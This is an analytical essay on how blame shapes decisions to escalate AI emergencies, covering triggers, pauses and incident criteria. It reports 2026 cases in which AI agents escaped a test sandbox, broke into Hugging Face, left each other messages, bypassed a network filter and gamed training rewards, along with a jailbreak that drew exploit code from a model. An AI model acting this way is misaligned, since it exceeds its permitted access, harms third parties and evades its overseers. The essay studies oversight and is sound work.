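# Institutional designs that change who is blamed for emergency decisions about AI

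## How blame affects the decision to raise an alarm

Companies, testing bodies and governments that deal with advanced AI sometimes have to decide, quickly and on partial evidence, whether a system is dangerous enough to need more than routine handling. An escalation is a move from routine handling to a stronger response, which can range from calling the decision-makers together to ordering a shutdown. Those who decide will have to answer for the result, and blame is the personal harm they suffer for it, whether legal, professional, political or reputational. How much blame they expect, and for which mistake, affects how early they act.

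Institutions can change people's expectations about blame. Public health, banking, finance, aviation and weather warning offer experience with four ways to do this: automatic triggers agreed in advance, decisions by a committee or board, legal protection for people who act in good faith, and reasons written down when the decision is made.

Several people may have to decide whether to raise an alarm about AI. The safety chief of a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) can press for holding back a release. An evaluator at an outside organisation that tests those models can report an alarming result, or rerun the test in the hope of a different one. A regulator can demand information or, where the law allows it, order a halt. A minister can convene a crisis committee. Each of them can err by escalating over a danger that turns out not to be real (a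 false alarm) or by failing to escalate over one that is (a missed warning).

### The threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that the danger is real, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed warning. An official who escalates pays F only if the danger is absent, so his expected cost is (1 − p)F. If he waits, he pays M only if the danger is real, and his expected cost is pM. Escalating is cheaper than waiting when pM exceeds (1 − p)F. Rearranging gives the decision threshold, the probability of real danger above which he escalates:

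t = F / (F + M)

How likely an emergency must be before an official raises the alarm depends on whether he weighs the harm to society or the blame he would face. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a false alarm does society 1 unit of harm and a missed warning does 50. Society does best if he raises the alarm once the probability of an emergency reaches 1/51, or about 2%. But if he would receive 4 units of blame for a false alarm and 6 for a missed warning, he minimizes his own expected blame by waiting until the probability reaches 4/10, or 40%.

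Suppose a danger has a 10% chance of being real. Society's expected loss is 5 units if an official waits and 0.9 if he escalates, so raising the alarm is better for society. But the official's expected blame is 0.6 units for waiting and 3.6 for escalating, so he keeps quiet even though he has read the evidence correctly. Better data would change his decision only if it raised his estimate of the probability of danger above 40%.

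To lower the official's threshold to 2%, his blame for a missed warning would have to rise from 6 to 200, or his blame for a false alarm would have to fall from 4 to 0.12. The first seems hard to achieve, because a person can lose his job only once, however large the disaster, while the public's loss has no such ceiling. Most officials also care about the public. If a unit of public loss weighs on the official as much as a unit of blame, his losses become 5 for a false alarm and 56 for a missed warning, and he acts at about 8%. This is much better than before but still about four times society's threshold.

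An official can be blamed even for a correct alarm, which the formula leaves out. When early escalation prevents a disaster, outsiders can see what looks exactly like a false alarm. Let q be the chance that an official who escalates against a real danger is blamed for a false alarm anyway. His threshold for escalating then rises to F / (M + (1 − q)F). The official in the example waits until he thinks the chance of real danger is 50% if q is one half, and 67% if q is 1.

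Blame can also make officials too quick to raise an alarm. An official might suffer little from his own false alarms, because the harm falls on other people, but expect a public inquiry into any disaster he missed. If a false alarm were 0.1 units bad for him and a missed disaster 10 units bad, he would escalate whenever he put the chance of disaster above about 1%, even for risks that society would rather accept. Shielding him further from blame for false alarms would make him escalate too readily even more often.

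For AI, the more obvious worry is that people will stay silent, because an alarm can usually be traced to one person, while many people share responsibility for silence. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses three hypothetical emergencies to examine how the US federal government would detect and handle them. In the loss-of-control scenario, some employees of the leading company expect its managers to let a new system do research that threatens national security, but they do not know whom to contact or when anyone would take them seriously. The company doubts its own safeguards but deploys the system internally because it fears that a less cautious competitor would overtake it. Some national security officials have heard of runaway AI progress but rank it below the other threats they monitor. After a catastrophe, the employees, the company's managers and the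 officials could each blame someone else.

The scenario shows how M can be small for everyone at once, but it is fiction, written about the government of 2024, and cannot show how often such situations occur. Wasil and colleagues' ten recommendations include emergency plans with "triggers" for activating them and a clearer division of responsibility among agencies. None of the ten deals with F, which is what happens to the official who activates a plan and turns out to be wrong.

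### Why officials build institutions around blame

Officials anticipate these costs and try to avoid them. *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver 1986), the classic statement of this idea, argues that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore keep awkward matters off the agenda, find scapegoats, leave difficult decisions to others and switch to whichever position is popular. They also give up discretion, even when keeping it would offer important chances to claim credit.

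Weaver's list also applies to AI alarms. A manager can keep a worrying test result off the agenda so that no one has to decide what to do about it. A regulator can refer it to another agency, or wait until a foreign counterpart has acted. Giving up discretion is the surprising strategy on the list, and the most useful one for design. Once a law ties pensions to a price index, for example, no legislator has to vote for or against the yearly rise. An official may accept a binding rule for the same reason. However, Weaver was writing about politicians who face voters, while a safety chief answers to a chief executive and a board, who may notice lost revenue much sooner than they notice a risk.

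In *The Blame Game* (2010), Hood found blame avoidance at every level of government and public organisations, not only among elected politicians. Boerbaitz's review of the book summarises Hood's three types of strategy. Presentational strategies try to change how an event looks, through spin, managing the media or avoiding attention. Agency strategies change who is formally responsible, and delegation is the clearest example. Policy strategies change what an organisation does and how, for instance by adopting strict protocols.

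The designs for AI alarms fit this scheme only roughly. An automatic trigger is a policy strategy because it is a strict protocol, and handing the decision to a committee is an agency strategy. Legal protection doesn't fit any of the three categories well, because it leaves the decision with the same person and limits the consequences they face. A written record is closest to a presentational strategy, but its author has to write it before knowing the outcome.

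A design should be judged by its effects, even if officials like it because it protects them from blame. Boerbaitz complains that such motives are nearly impossible to prove, since an agency head who delegates may want cover or may honestly think that the experts will do better. That is a fair objection to a theory of why officials act, but it matters less to someone choosing a design. Hood also answers it by noting that a director who hands some of his powers to an advisory board after a failure may both deflect future blame and improve the agency.

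Organisations may respond to demands for openness by trying to avoid blame. Hood and Rothstein (2001), in *Risk regulation under pressure*, studied how organisations in six British systems of risk regulation responded to such demands. Only three of the systems came under substantial pressure. Their responses varied, but the overall pattern fitted a mixture of two explanations, that organisations carried on by their own internal logic and that they moved through stages of response aimed at preventing blame. Three cases cannot support a general law, but they are a reason not to assume that an organisation will take on a new duty of openness in the spirit the reformers intended.

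Officials may also overestimate how much they gain by dodging blame. In *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, Miller and Reeves report experiments using both stylised and real crises. The public thought better of executives as leaders when they accepted responsibility than when they deflected it, though executives did better still by avoiding the crisis. These results concern elected executives after a crisis has happened, so they provide little evidence about a mid-level regulator facing a lawsuit. Still, officials base their decisions on the blame they expect, and they may expect more than they would receive.

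### Four ways to move blame

An automatic trigger is a rule, fixed in advance, that ties an observable condition to a set action, and it changes who appears to have decided. Suppose a developer has promised to withhold any model that scores above a stated level on a test of help with biological weapons. When a model scores above that level, the safety chief can point out that he applied the rule, and much of the blame for a needless delay goes to the people who wrote it months earlier. The trigger also increases his blame for releasing a dangerous model, because to release it he must sign an override, a recorded decision not to take the action the rule requires. If the blame he expects for a needless delay falls from 4 units to 1, and the blame he expects for a harmful release rises from 6 to 9, the probability of danger at which he would withhold the model falls from 40% to 10%.

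A decision body is a committee or board that makes or formally advises on the decision, and it divides the blame among several people. Dividing the blame does not by itself make members more willing to raise an alarm. If five members each take a fifth of the blame for either error, each faces 0.8 for a false alarm and 1.2 for a missed warning, and the threshold stays at 40% because it depends only on the ratio between the two. The committee will act earlier than the lone official if it spreads blame for false alarms more thinly than blame for missed warnings. It may also act earlier because its members know more between them, but this effect is separate from blame.

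Legal protection limits the consequences for the person making the decision without moving the decision to someone else. An immunity bars lawsuits or punishment for a class of decisions, while a safe harbor protects people who meet stated conditions. Many such laws require good faith, which means acting on an honest belief and using the power for its proper purpose. How much the law changes the level of evidence a person needs before raising an alarm depends on whether it removes the penalty for a false alarm or for a missed emergency. The person's reputation can still suffer in either case.

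A decision record is a dated account of the evidence, options, reasons and any dissent, written when the decision is made. People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, so a record from before the outcome lets an inquiry see what the official could have known. It can also hurt the official if the reasons in it were poor.

None of these designs eliminates blame, and it would be a mistake to try. Hood argues that blame can help to pin down responsibility. In the formula, if an official faces no blame for either error, F and M are both zero and the threshold is undefined. He may then follow his conscience, but he may instead follow his own convenience or his superior's wishes. Removing blame also doesn't remove the harm from a bad decision. A company that halts a product for no good reason still loses money, whether or not it can sue.

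Reallocating blame means moving it to where it does more good. A trigger moves some of it to the people who wrote the rule, who had time to think. A record of the decision makes it possible to blame people for bad reasoning rather than bad luck. The same designs can also leave nobody in particular to blame. Hood describes failed attempts to trace accountability, and organisations whose procedures seem to ensure that no one is responsible for anything. An example would be a committee that has immunity, follows a rule it did not write, and keeps minutes that record no disagreement.

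### Two tests for a design

A design can be tested on whether it brings justified escalation sooner and whether it keeps unjustified escalation rare. Neither test is much use alone, because an alarm that sounds all the time passes only the first and an official who never acts passes only the second.

An escalation is justified if the evidence at the time put the probability of danger above society's threshold, whatever happened later. With a threshold of 2%, about 98 of every 100 alarms that officials raise right at the threshold will prove false, even though raising each one was the correct decision. A run of false alarms is therefore weak evidence against a design, and a record with no false alarms may mean that its threshold is far too high. The 2% threshold applies only when the response does little harm. If escalating did 25 units of harm to society instead of 1, the threshold would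 be 33%, which is a reason to look first for steps that officials can undo.

The tests are hard to apply because a missed warning is discovered only if the danger arrives, and a justified alarm that worked may leave no evidence of the disaster it prevented. Weather services can compare forecasts with storms year after year, but people deciding about dangerous AI systems have no comparable series of cases. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from other fields, where the harm from a missed warning relative to a false alarm may be very different.

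## Choosing first steps that can be undone

Someone has to decide what an alarm will trigger before anyone decides who should raise it or on what evidence. The harm from a false alarm, F, depends mostly on the response. If a missed warning would do society 50 units of harm, a shutdown that does 25 units is justified only when the chance of danger is above 33%. A two-week pause that does 0.5 units of harm and protects just as well is justified above about 1%.

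A cheaper step may also protect less. If a step averts only a share a of the harm, the threshold becomes:

t = F / (F + aM)

A pause that causes a loss of 0.5 units and averts half the harm is worth ordering once the probability of harm reaches about 2%. If the pause averts only a hundredth of the harm, the threshold is 50%, and the pause is harder to justify than the shutdown.

A pause can also give people time to find out whether the danger is real. At a 10% chance of danger, an immediate shutdown has an expected loss of 22.5 units, compared with 5 for doing nothing and 0.45 for a pause that holds the danger off while investigators learn the truth. The official would therefore be right to order the pause but not the shutdown. This relies on the strong assumption that the investigators learn the truth before the pause ends.

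Small steps also reduce the blame an official risks by acting. In the earlier example, expected blame kept the official silent when the chance of real danger was below 40%. He would order a short pause at about 8% if a needless pause brought him only 0.5 units of blame, instead of the 4 for a needless shutdown. But a small step can also give him an excuse to go no further. If calling a meeting cuts his blame for a missed warning from 6 units to 3, because he can say that he did something, his threshold for ordering the shutdown rises from 40% to 57%.

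A reversible step is an escalation that people can undo within a stated time and with losses known beforehand. Many pauses that seem reversible don't meet both conditions.

### A ladder of responses

The table sets out six responses, roughly from cheapest to most expensive. An official facing strong evidence can skip the cheap ones.

| Step | Who can order it | How fast | Cost if the danger is absent | What nobody can restore |
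|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convene the decision-makers | On-call staff or the safety chief | Within an hour | Staff time | Confidentiality, if word gets out |
| Monitor more closely | Safety or security team | Hours with existing tools, weeks with new ones | Computing power and reviewers' time | Very little |
| Restrict the model's tools and network access | Security team or head of research | Minutes to a day | Blocked experiments | Research time |
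| Pause a training run | Company leaders, or duty staff to whom they delegate the power | Under an hour for one run, days for a whole research program | Idle staff and machines, a later release | Calendar time, and perhaps a lead over rivals |
| Suspend customer access | Chief executive, or a government with legal authority | The same day | Lost revenue and interrupted work | Missed deadlines and customers who leave |
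| Order a shutdown | A government with legal authority, or a company for its own model | Hours if the authority is clear, much longer if it is not | All of the above, with no fixed end | Everything lost in the meantime, and the model itself if someone deletes it |

Closer monitoring takes a modest amount of computing power. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. According to the same post, when the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages duty staff on the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the flag is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

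Training is fairly easy to undo because developers save copies of a model as they go. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic describes finding in February that a model in training had learned to game its rewards. The company went back to a copy from before the behavior appeared and lost three days of training. Even a shutdown is partly reversible if the company keeps the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A government's legal authority to order a shutdown is unsettled, and proposed statutes would change it.

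### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models ran with some safeguards switched off, in an environment OpenAI had tried to isolate from the internet. Agents, which are models that work through tasks on their own, got out of that environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to the test. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's August technical report.

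- 27 June: A security tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research network. Responders trace it to a hacking evaluation, and on-call staff advise that they do not need to stop the run.
- 5 July: After an internal software server fails, responders discover that someone has gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI takes the server offline and revokes the agents' credentials.
- 7 July: OpenAI resumes its hacking evaluations. Agents reach the public internet the next day.
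- 11 to 13 July: Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who carried it out.
- 19 July: OpenAI receives another alert at 12:03 UTC. Responders begin stopping the evaluation at 17:37.
- 20 July: OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, informs Hugging Face, blocks the evaluation and cuts research workloads off from outside networks.
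- 21 July: OpenAI discloses its part publicly.
- 25 July: OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model that did most of the damage.
- 18 August: OpenAI announces that it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run is still on hold.
- 28 August: OpenAI restarts the large run.

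The least disruptive opportunity to intervene came on 27 June, when staff could have stopped the evaluation. Stopping an evaluation causes some delay, but staff can run it again later, so slight evidence of danger should have been enough to justify stopping. The on-call staff may have thought that agents probing a network were doing what a hacking test requires. Nothing in OpenAI's account shows that they feared blame for stopping the evaluation. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

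The parts of that account that matter most here have had little outside checking. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI limited them to events between 7 and 13 July. The advice of 27 June and the decision to take the server offline both fall outside those dates.

OpenAI took a reversible step on 5 July by pausing testing, but it ended the pause too soon. The pause caused little disruption and was supposed to give people time to learn what was happening. OpenAI rebuilt the server, closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing two days later. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not know that agents were leaving each other messages on the server, or why this mattered. After testing resumed, the agents found other routes.

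OpenAI also seems to have been slow to tell Hugging Face because it didn't know its models were involved. By its own account, it found evidence of its involvement only on 20 July and contacted Hugging Face that day. The Tom's Hardware headline *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* could suggest instead that OpenAI withheld the news. Hugging Face had meanwhile reported the break-in to law enforcement. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he saw no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

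Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it escalated its response quickly and mostly kept its measures narrow. It first paused frontier models on research machines where they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then restored a limited, more secure way of running code and went through the remaining workloads one at a time. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, as Fortune (2026) reported when OpenAI announced the August pause. OpenAI says the new security requirements brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gives no figure.

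OpenAI also slowed down because it had early evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might be able to carry out very serious cyberattacks. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack. The company voluntarily told the US government that it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it restarted the large training run after adding new safety and security requirements, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

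OpenAI paused again in September. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) dates the trigger to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had tools. This was 23 days after the August restart. The Associated Press (2026) instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer, and reported that OpenAI would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards, which leaves OpenAI to decide when it has met that condition.

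### Anthropic's pauses

Nolan (2026) described Anthropic as the second of the leading laboratories to reveal a training pause over rogue agents. The company had reported on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents during outside testing. Days later the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorized actions in one of the institute's tests. Anthropic paused outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models and, more briefly, its internal evaluations. It also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

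An environment here is a set of tasks and rewards used to train a model. Anthropic paused only the risky environments, so other training continued while it built a system to detect and block attempts to break out. By the end of August most of the training had resumed, but some environments still needed human review.

Anthropic had already tried a different sort of pause in April, when nobody outside the company was demanding one. It froze changes to its training environments for about a month because it was producing new ones faster than it could check them. During the freeze it found problems that normal work had missed, flagging more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstating them only after repairs. Around the same time it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*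 (2026) notes that product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of its next model's pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of training, from November to January. The company had decided that the model needed better protection against theft and more reliable behavior, though no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, which dozens had already joined. Delaying a run before it starts avoids having to stop it halfway, and staff can do other useful work in the meantime.

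The November delay comes closest of these pauses to the definition of a reversible step, because Anthropic named a date for resuming and an approximate length of at least six weeks. The date could move, though, because Amodei wrote, "We will extend the delay if we are not satisfied", as quoted in IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. Anthropic also held back the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of another.

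Anthropic was still open to blame after it chose to pause. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the announcement came eleven days after the company's shares began trading, so it had new shareholders to answer to. Critics have long accused the company of using safety fears to obtain rules that would hurt competitors, and Amodei's essay paired the delay with a call for federal legislation. The suspicion is hard to test, but a safety chief should expect it whenever a company lobbies while pausing.

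A company can also pause over a danger that turns out not to exist. Before one earlier release, Anthropic's staff feared that a model had become capable enough to require stronger safeguards under company policy. They worked for almost a week and concluded that it had not, according to a magazine profile reposted by Readwise. Anthropic released the model a little late. Amodei called the delay "painful" because of competition, though it was short for a false alarm. Such pauses can evidently last much longer. Amodei has also said, at a Council on Foreign Relations event, that the company held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure whether the model was safe.

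### The government's suspension of two Anthropic models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of partners working on cyber defense. Three days later, at 5:21pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government had not ordered this general shutdown.

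The government issued the order under its national security powers over exports. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the concern. The company later learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. DW reports that the government cited potential vulnerabilities that could allow misuse.

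The Commerce Department lifted its controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Mythos 5 had returned to some American organizations on 26 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide on 1 July. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped its licence requirement in exchange for security commitments from Anthropic, including looking for security risks proactively and cooperating with the government.

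Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the episode as productive, saying the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). Anthropic trained a new filter during the suspension, and claims in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. A defender can say the order got a weakness fixed quickly and did not last long.

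Anthropic objected that the weakness did not justify the response. In its tests, several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. The company argued that developers could release almost nothing if governments recalled models over flaws this narrow. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so under a statute with a fair and transparent process. In *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Hendrix (2026) likewise took the order as further evidence that the field needs more stable regulation.

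Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the danger small, and officials may have known things they did not share. Still, its tests are specific, and other laboratories could repeat them. If the results hold up, the order was probably a false alarm about this technique. Whether the order was justified depends on what officials knew on 12 June, and they gave the company too little in writing for outsiders to judge.

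Officials could conceivably have asked Anthropic to block the reported technique, or to withhold hacking-related answers while it worked on a filter, and ordered a suspension only if that failed. Instead, the 12 June order cut off a model that Anthropic had deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". The order also created work for other companies. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality.

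A company loses revenue and research time during a pause, so it has reason to wait too long before choosing one, while officials bear neither loss and have more reason to impose one too readily. The company can also use its own test results to design a narrow pause, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in August, but it decides for itself when the pause has achieved its purpose. In June, Anthropic needed the government's agreement to resume. Requiring that agreement protects the public better if the company's judgment is poor, but it gives officials leverage over the company even if its judgment is good.

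### What a pause cannot give back

A company that pauses training can resume from a saved copy, but it loses the time in between. Mathur reports Amodei's view that leading US developers are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. If a US rival is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up nearly half the lead. The same delay uses up 12% to 23% of the lead over Chinese models. These are upper estimates, because Anthropic's smaller research projects continued.

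When one company overtakes another, the public loses only if the new leader is less careful. That risk was part of Anthropic's case for retreating in February 2026 from an earlier pledge to pause if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. A company that pauses loses less of its lead if its rivals pause too. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some work during the summer after separate incidents, but a company can't plan on its competitors having one at the same time. Agreeing in advance to pause together would solve this, if antitrust law allows it.

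Suspending a model can also harm the users who depend on it. The partners using Mythos 5 for cyber defense had no access for at least two weeks, and any flaw they would have found in that time stayed open for longer. People with less specialised needs could switch to Anthropic's other models, which the order did not cover. A company can plan ahead by keeping an older model available, which makes suspending a new one much easier to undo. This does not work for a model whose weights are already public, because there is no central access to suspend.

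Some people also worry that a pause, once begun, will be hard to end, though the experience of 2026 offers little support for this so far. OpenAI restarted its large run within weeks, and the Commerce Department lifted its controls in 18 days. OpenAI's pause in early July is the one that plainly went wrong, and the problem was that it ended too soon. People worry because each further week seems a small loss next to a catastrophe, and because the person who approves the restart can expect blame if something goes wrong, while nobody in particular gets blamed for a third extension. One remedy is a rule that a pause expires unless someone renews it.

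Even a pause that ends on time can leave restrictions behind. Fable 5 came back with a filter that Anthropic says flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. The company has promised to refine the filter but has not given a date.

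## Setting an automatic trigger

Most of the pauses of 2026 began because someone judged, at the time, that the evidence was bad enough. A company can instead decide beforehand what evidence will start a pause, so that nobody has to argue for one during an emergency. Developers usually write such rules as if-then commitments, which are promises to take specified measures if a model reaches a stated capability. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that twelve companies had published safety policies of this type by December 2025.

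### The parts of a trigger

Suppose a developer adopts this rule for a model in training. If the model completes 20% of a fixed set of hacking tasks in any test during a two-week period, and an outside evaluator confirms the result, staff will cut off the model's internet access within four hours unless the chief executive signs an override. The rule has seven parts, and a mistake in any of them can disable it.

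The indicator is the share of hacking tasks the model completes. A developer can measure this in an afternoon, but it is only a proxy for the real concern, whether the model could break into a company. More direct indicators tend to be harder to observe in time to act.

The level is 20%. A lower level catches danger earlier but raises more false alarms. A developer can set two levels with different responses instead of choosing a single compromise. Zhang and colleagues describe a Chinese framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI that has "yellow lines" and "red lines". A model near a yellow line gets more protection and oversight, and crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on its further development or release.

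The time window determines which results count together. If it is short, small incidents spread over several months never add up to enough to activate the trigger. If it is very long, the trigger may stay on permanently, and people will learn to ignore it.

Someone also has to certify that the model has reached the level, and this step can bring back much of the discretion that a trigger removes. An evaluator who fears blame for a needless pause can dismiss a score of 21% as a glitch. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that disputes over where a threshold lies, or whether a model has crossed it, can block coordinated action. They add that developers publish quite different thresholds and that nobody has a reliable way to confirm a crossing. A rule can reduce these disputes by specifying how many attempts the model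 gets and which tools it may use. It can also treat an unresolved dispute as a crossing.

The action a trigger requires should be specific enough that two people reading the rule would do the same thing. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), requires signatories to give only a "high-level description" of the safeguards they would need at each level of risk.

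Under the same code, a developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. For the attack on Hugging Face, a countdown of this kind would have started a week late, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. Starting the countdown at the first unexplained alert gives a company more reason to investigate quickly.

The last part of the trigger is an override. Indicators fail, and without an override, a scoring error would force a company to pause. The person who signs the override should be senior enough to be held responsible for the consequences, and preferably should not run the product that the pause would delay.

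### Where the blame goes

With an automatic trigger, the people who wrote the rule take on much of the blame for a needless pause. They can bear it better than the duty officer who applied the rule, because they can defend the rule by how it performs over many cases. But they can also anticipate the blame, and may protect themselves by choosing a threshold that no model will reach soon or wording that nobody can apply.

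The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, unintentionally gives large frontier developers a reason to set lenient thresholds. The law requires them to publish a safety framework that covers their thresholds, but lets them choose the levels. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a company breaks its own framework, so a company can reduce its risk of a penalty by committing to less.

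Under an "override and explain" clause, anyone who wants to skip a required action, such as a pause, must sign a written statement of reasons before the deadline. The pause otherwise happens by default, and if someone overrides it, a later inquiry can see who signed, when and why. Without the clause, routine work can continue without anyone deciding against a pause, and after a disaster it may be impossible to find out who chose to carry on. An override should also expire after a fixed period, because otherwise a single signature could disable the trigger permanently.

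Existing rules are only a partial solution. Signatories of the European Commission's code must review their frameworks at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, and each review must cover any departures from the framework and the reasons for them. A serious departure should prompt an earlier review, but the explanation for a minor one can come up to a year after the decision, when whoever writes it may already know how the decision turned out.

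A company can also avoid an override by changing the rule. Under SB 53 it must publish a justification for any material change to its framework, but it has 30 days to do so. Anthropic made such a change when it retreated from its pledge to pause. Zhang and colleagues quote METR's policy director, who feared that abandoning yes-or-no thresholds could let risk rise gradually without anyone reacting. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause. A looser level could apply only to models whose training begins after the change, so that nobody can relax a rule to let a particular model through.

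### Harm, events and doubt

Triggers differ in how much has to go wrong before they apply. A harm trigger starts a response after someone is injured or suffers a loss. It produces few false alarms, and an official who acts on it risks little blame, because everyone can see the damage. But it comes too late for the first victims, and it protects the public from a catastrophe only if smaller harms come before it.

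An event trigger starts a response when something dangerous happens, whether or not it has hurt anyone yet. The International Health Regulations, which govern how countries report outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO), list diseases that countries must always report, including smallpox, SARS and new forms of influenza that infect people. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, note that a single case is enough to require a report. A health official who finds one smallpox patient does not have to predict an epidemic before reporting the case, and nobody can reasonably blame him for reporting it.

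The list works partly because it requires little of a country, which only has to notify the WHO. The WHO's leadership and a committee of experts handle the much larger question of whether to declare an international emergency. An equivalent list for AI might include the theft of a model's weights or a model escaping its developer's control. Gomez and colleagues argue for acting before harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the cause and the eventual damage. But no test for loss of control is comparable to the laboratory tests that can confirm smallpox.

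A doubt trigger starts a response when people cannot show that a danger is absent. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards with Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues report that it did so because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached a dangerous level of capability. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its duty staff is also a doubt trigger.

Ruling out a dangerous ability can take a lot of testing. If a model's true success rate at a dangerous task is r, the chance that it fails n independent attempts in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. After 20 straight failures, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 14%. Lowering that bound to 2% takes 149 straight failures, and both bounds assume that the model performed as well as it could. As models improve, developers may be able to rule out less and less, so a doubt trigger could end up applying to every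 new model. It therefore suits measures that a company can keep in place for a long time, such as the extra protection that Anthropic chose in 2025.

### A test of incident criteria

Gomez and colleagues wanted to know whether rules for reporting AI incidents catch the incidents they are meant to catch. They wrote their own set of eight criteria, borrowing from public health, finance and other fields, and arranged them as a flowchart:

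1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military systems?
3. Did the incident involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of model weights, or a developer's loss of control? If so, escalate without waiting for harm.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with others in a set period? If so, assess them together.
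5. What kind of harm has occurred, and is it severe or catastrophic?
6. Does containing it require countries to coordinate?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Did a near miss reveal a weakness that threatens other systems or countries?

An incident ends in one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate a response, "alert" means that they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means that no international response is needed. The researchers worked through ten incidents, varying details such as the number of countries affected to see when the result would change. The incidents themselves came out as follows:

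- Escalate: a spying campaign in which state-sponsored hackers used Claude, mass production of sexualised fake images with the chatbot Grok, psychological harm among chatbot users, a Russian-funded influence campaign, and the seeding of AI training data with Russian propaganda.
- Alert: an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and a coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work.
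- Discard: an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, the Israeli military's use of AI to select targets, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting.

The discarded cases show the limits of the criteria. In the ricin case, investigators had not confirmed that AI was involved, and a rule based on doubt would have kept the case open. The school shooting may have involved the kind of missed warning that better institutions should prevent, but it fell outside the framework because AI had not caused the attack.

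The Grok and psychological-harm results also depended on judgment. Both cases escalated because the researchers grouped many small harms together and judged the total severe. But the paper reports that neither case reached the "severe" level in any single category of harm, and the framework has no method for adding up moderate harms across categories. Other assessors could have applied the same criteria and not escalated.

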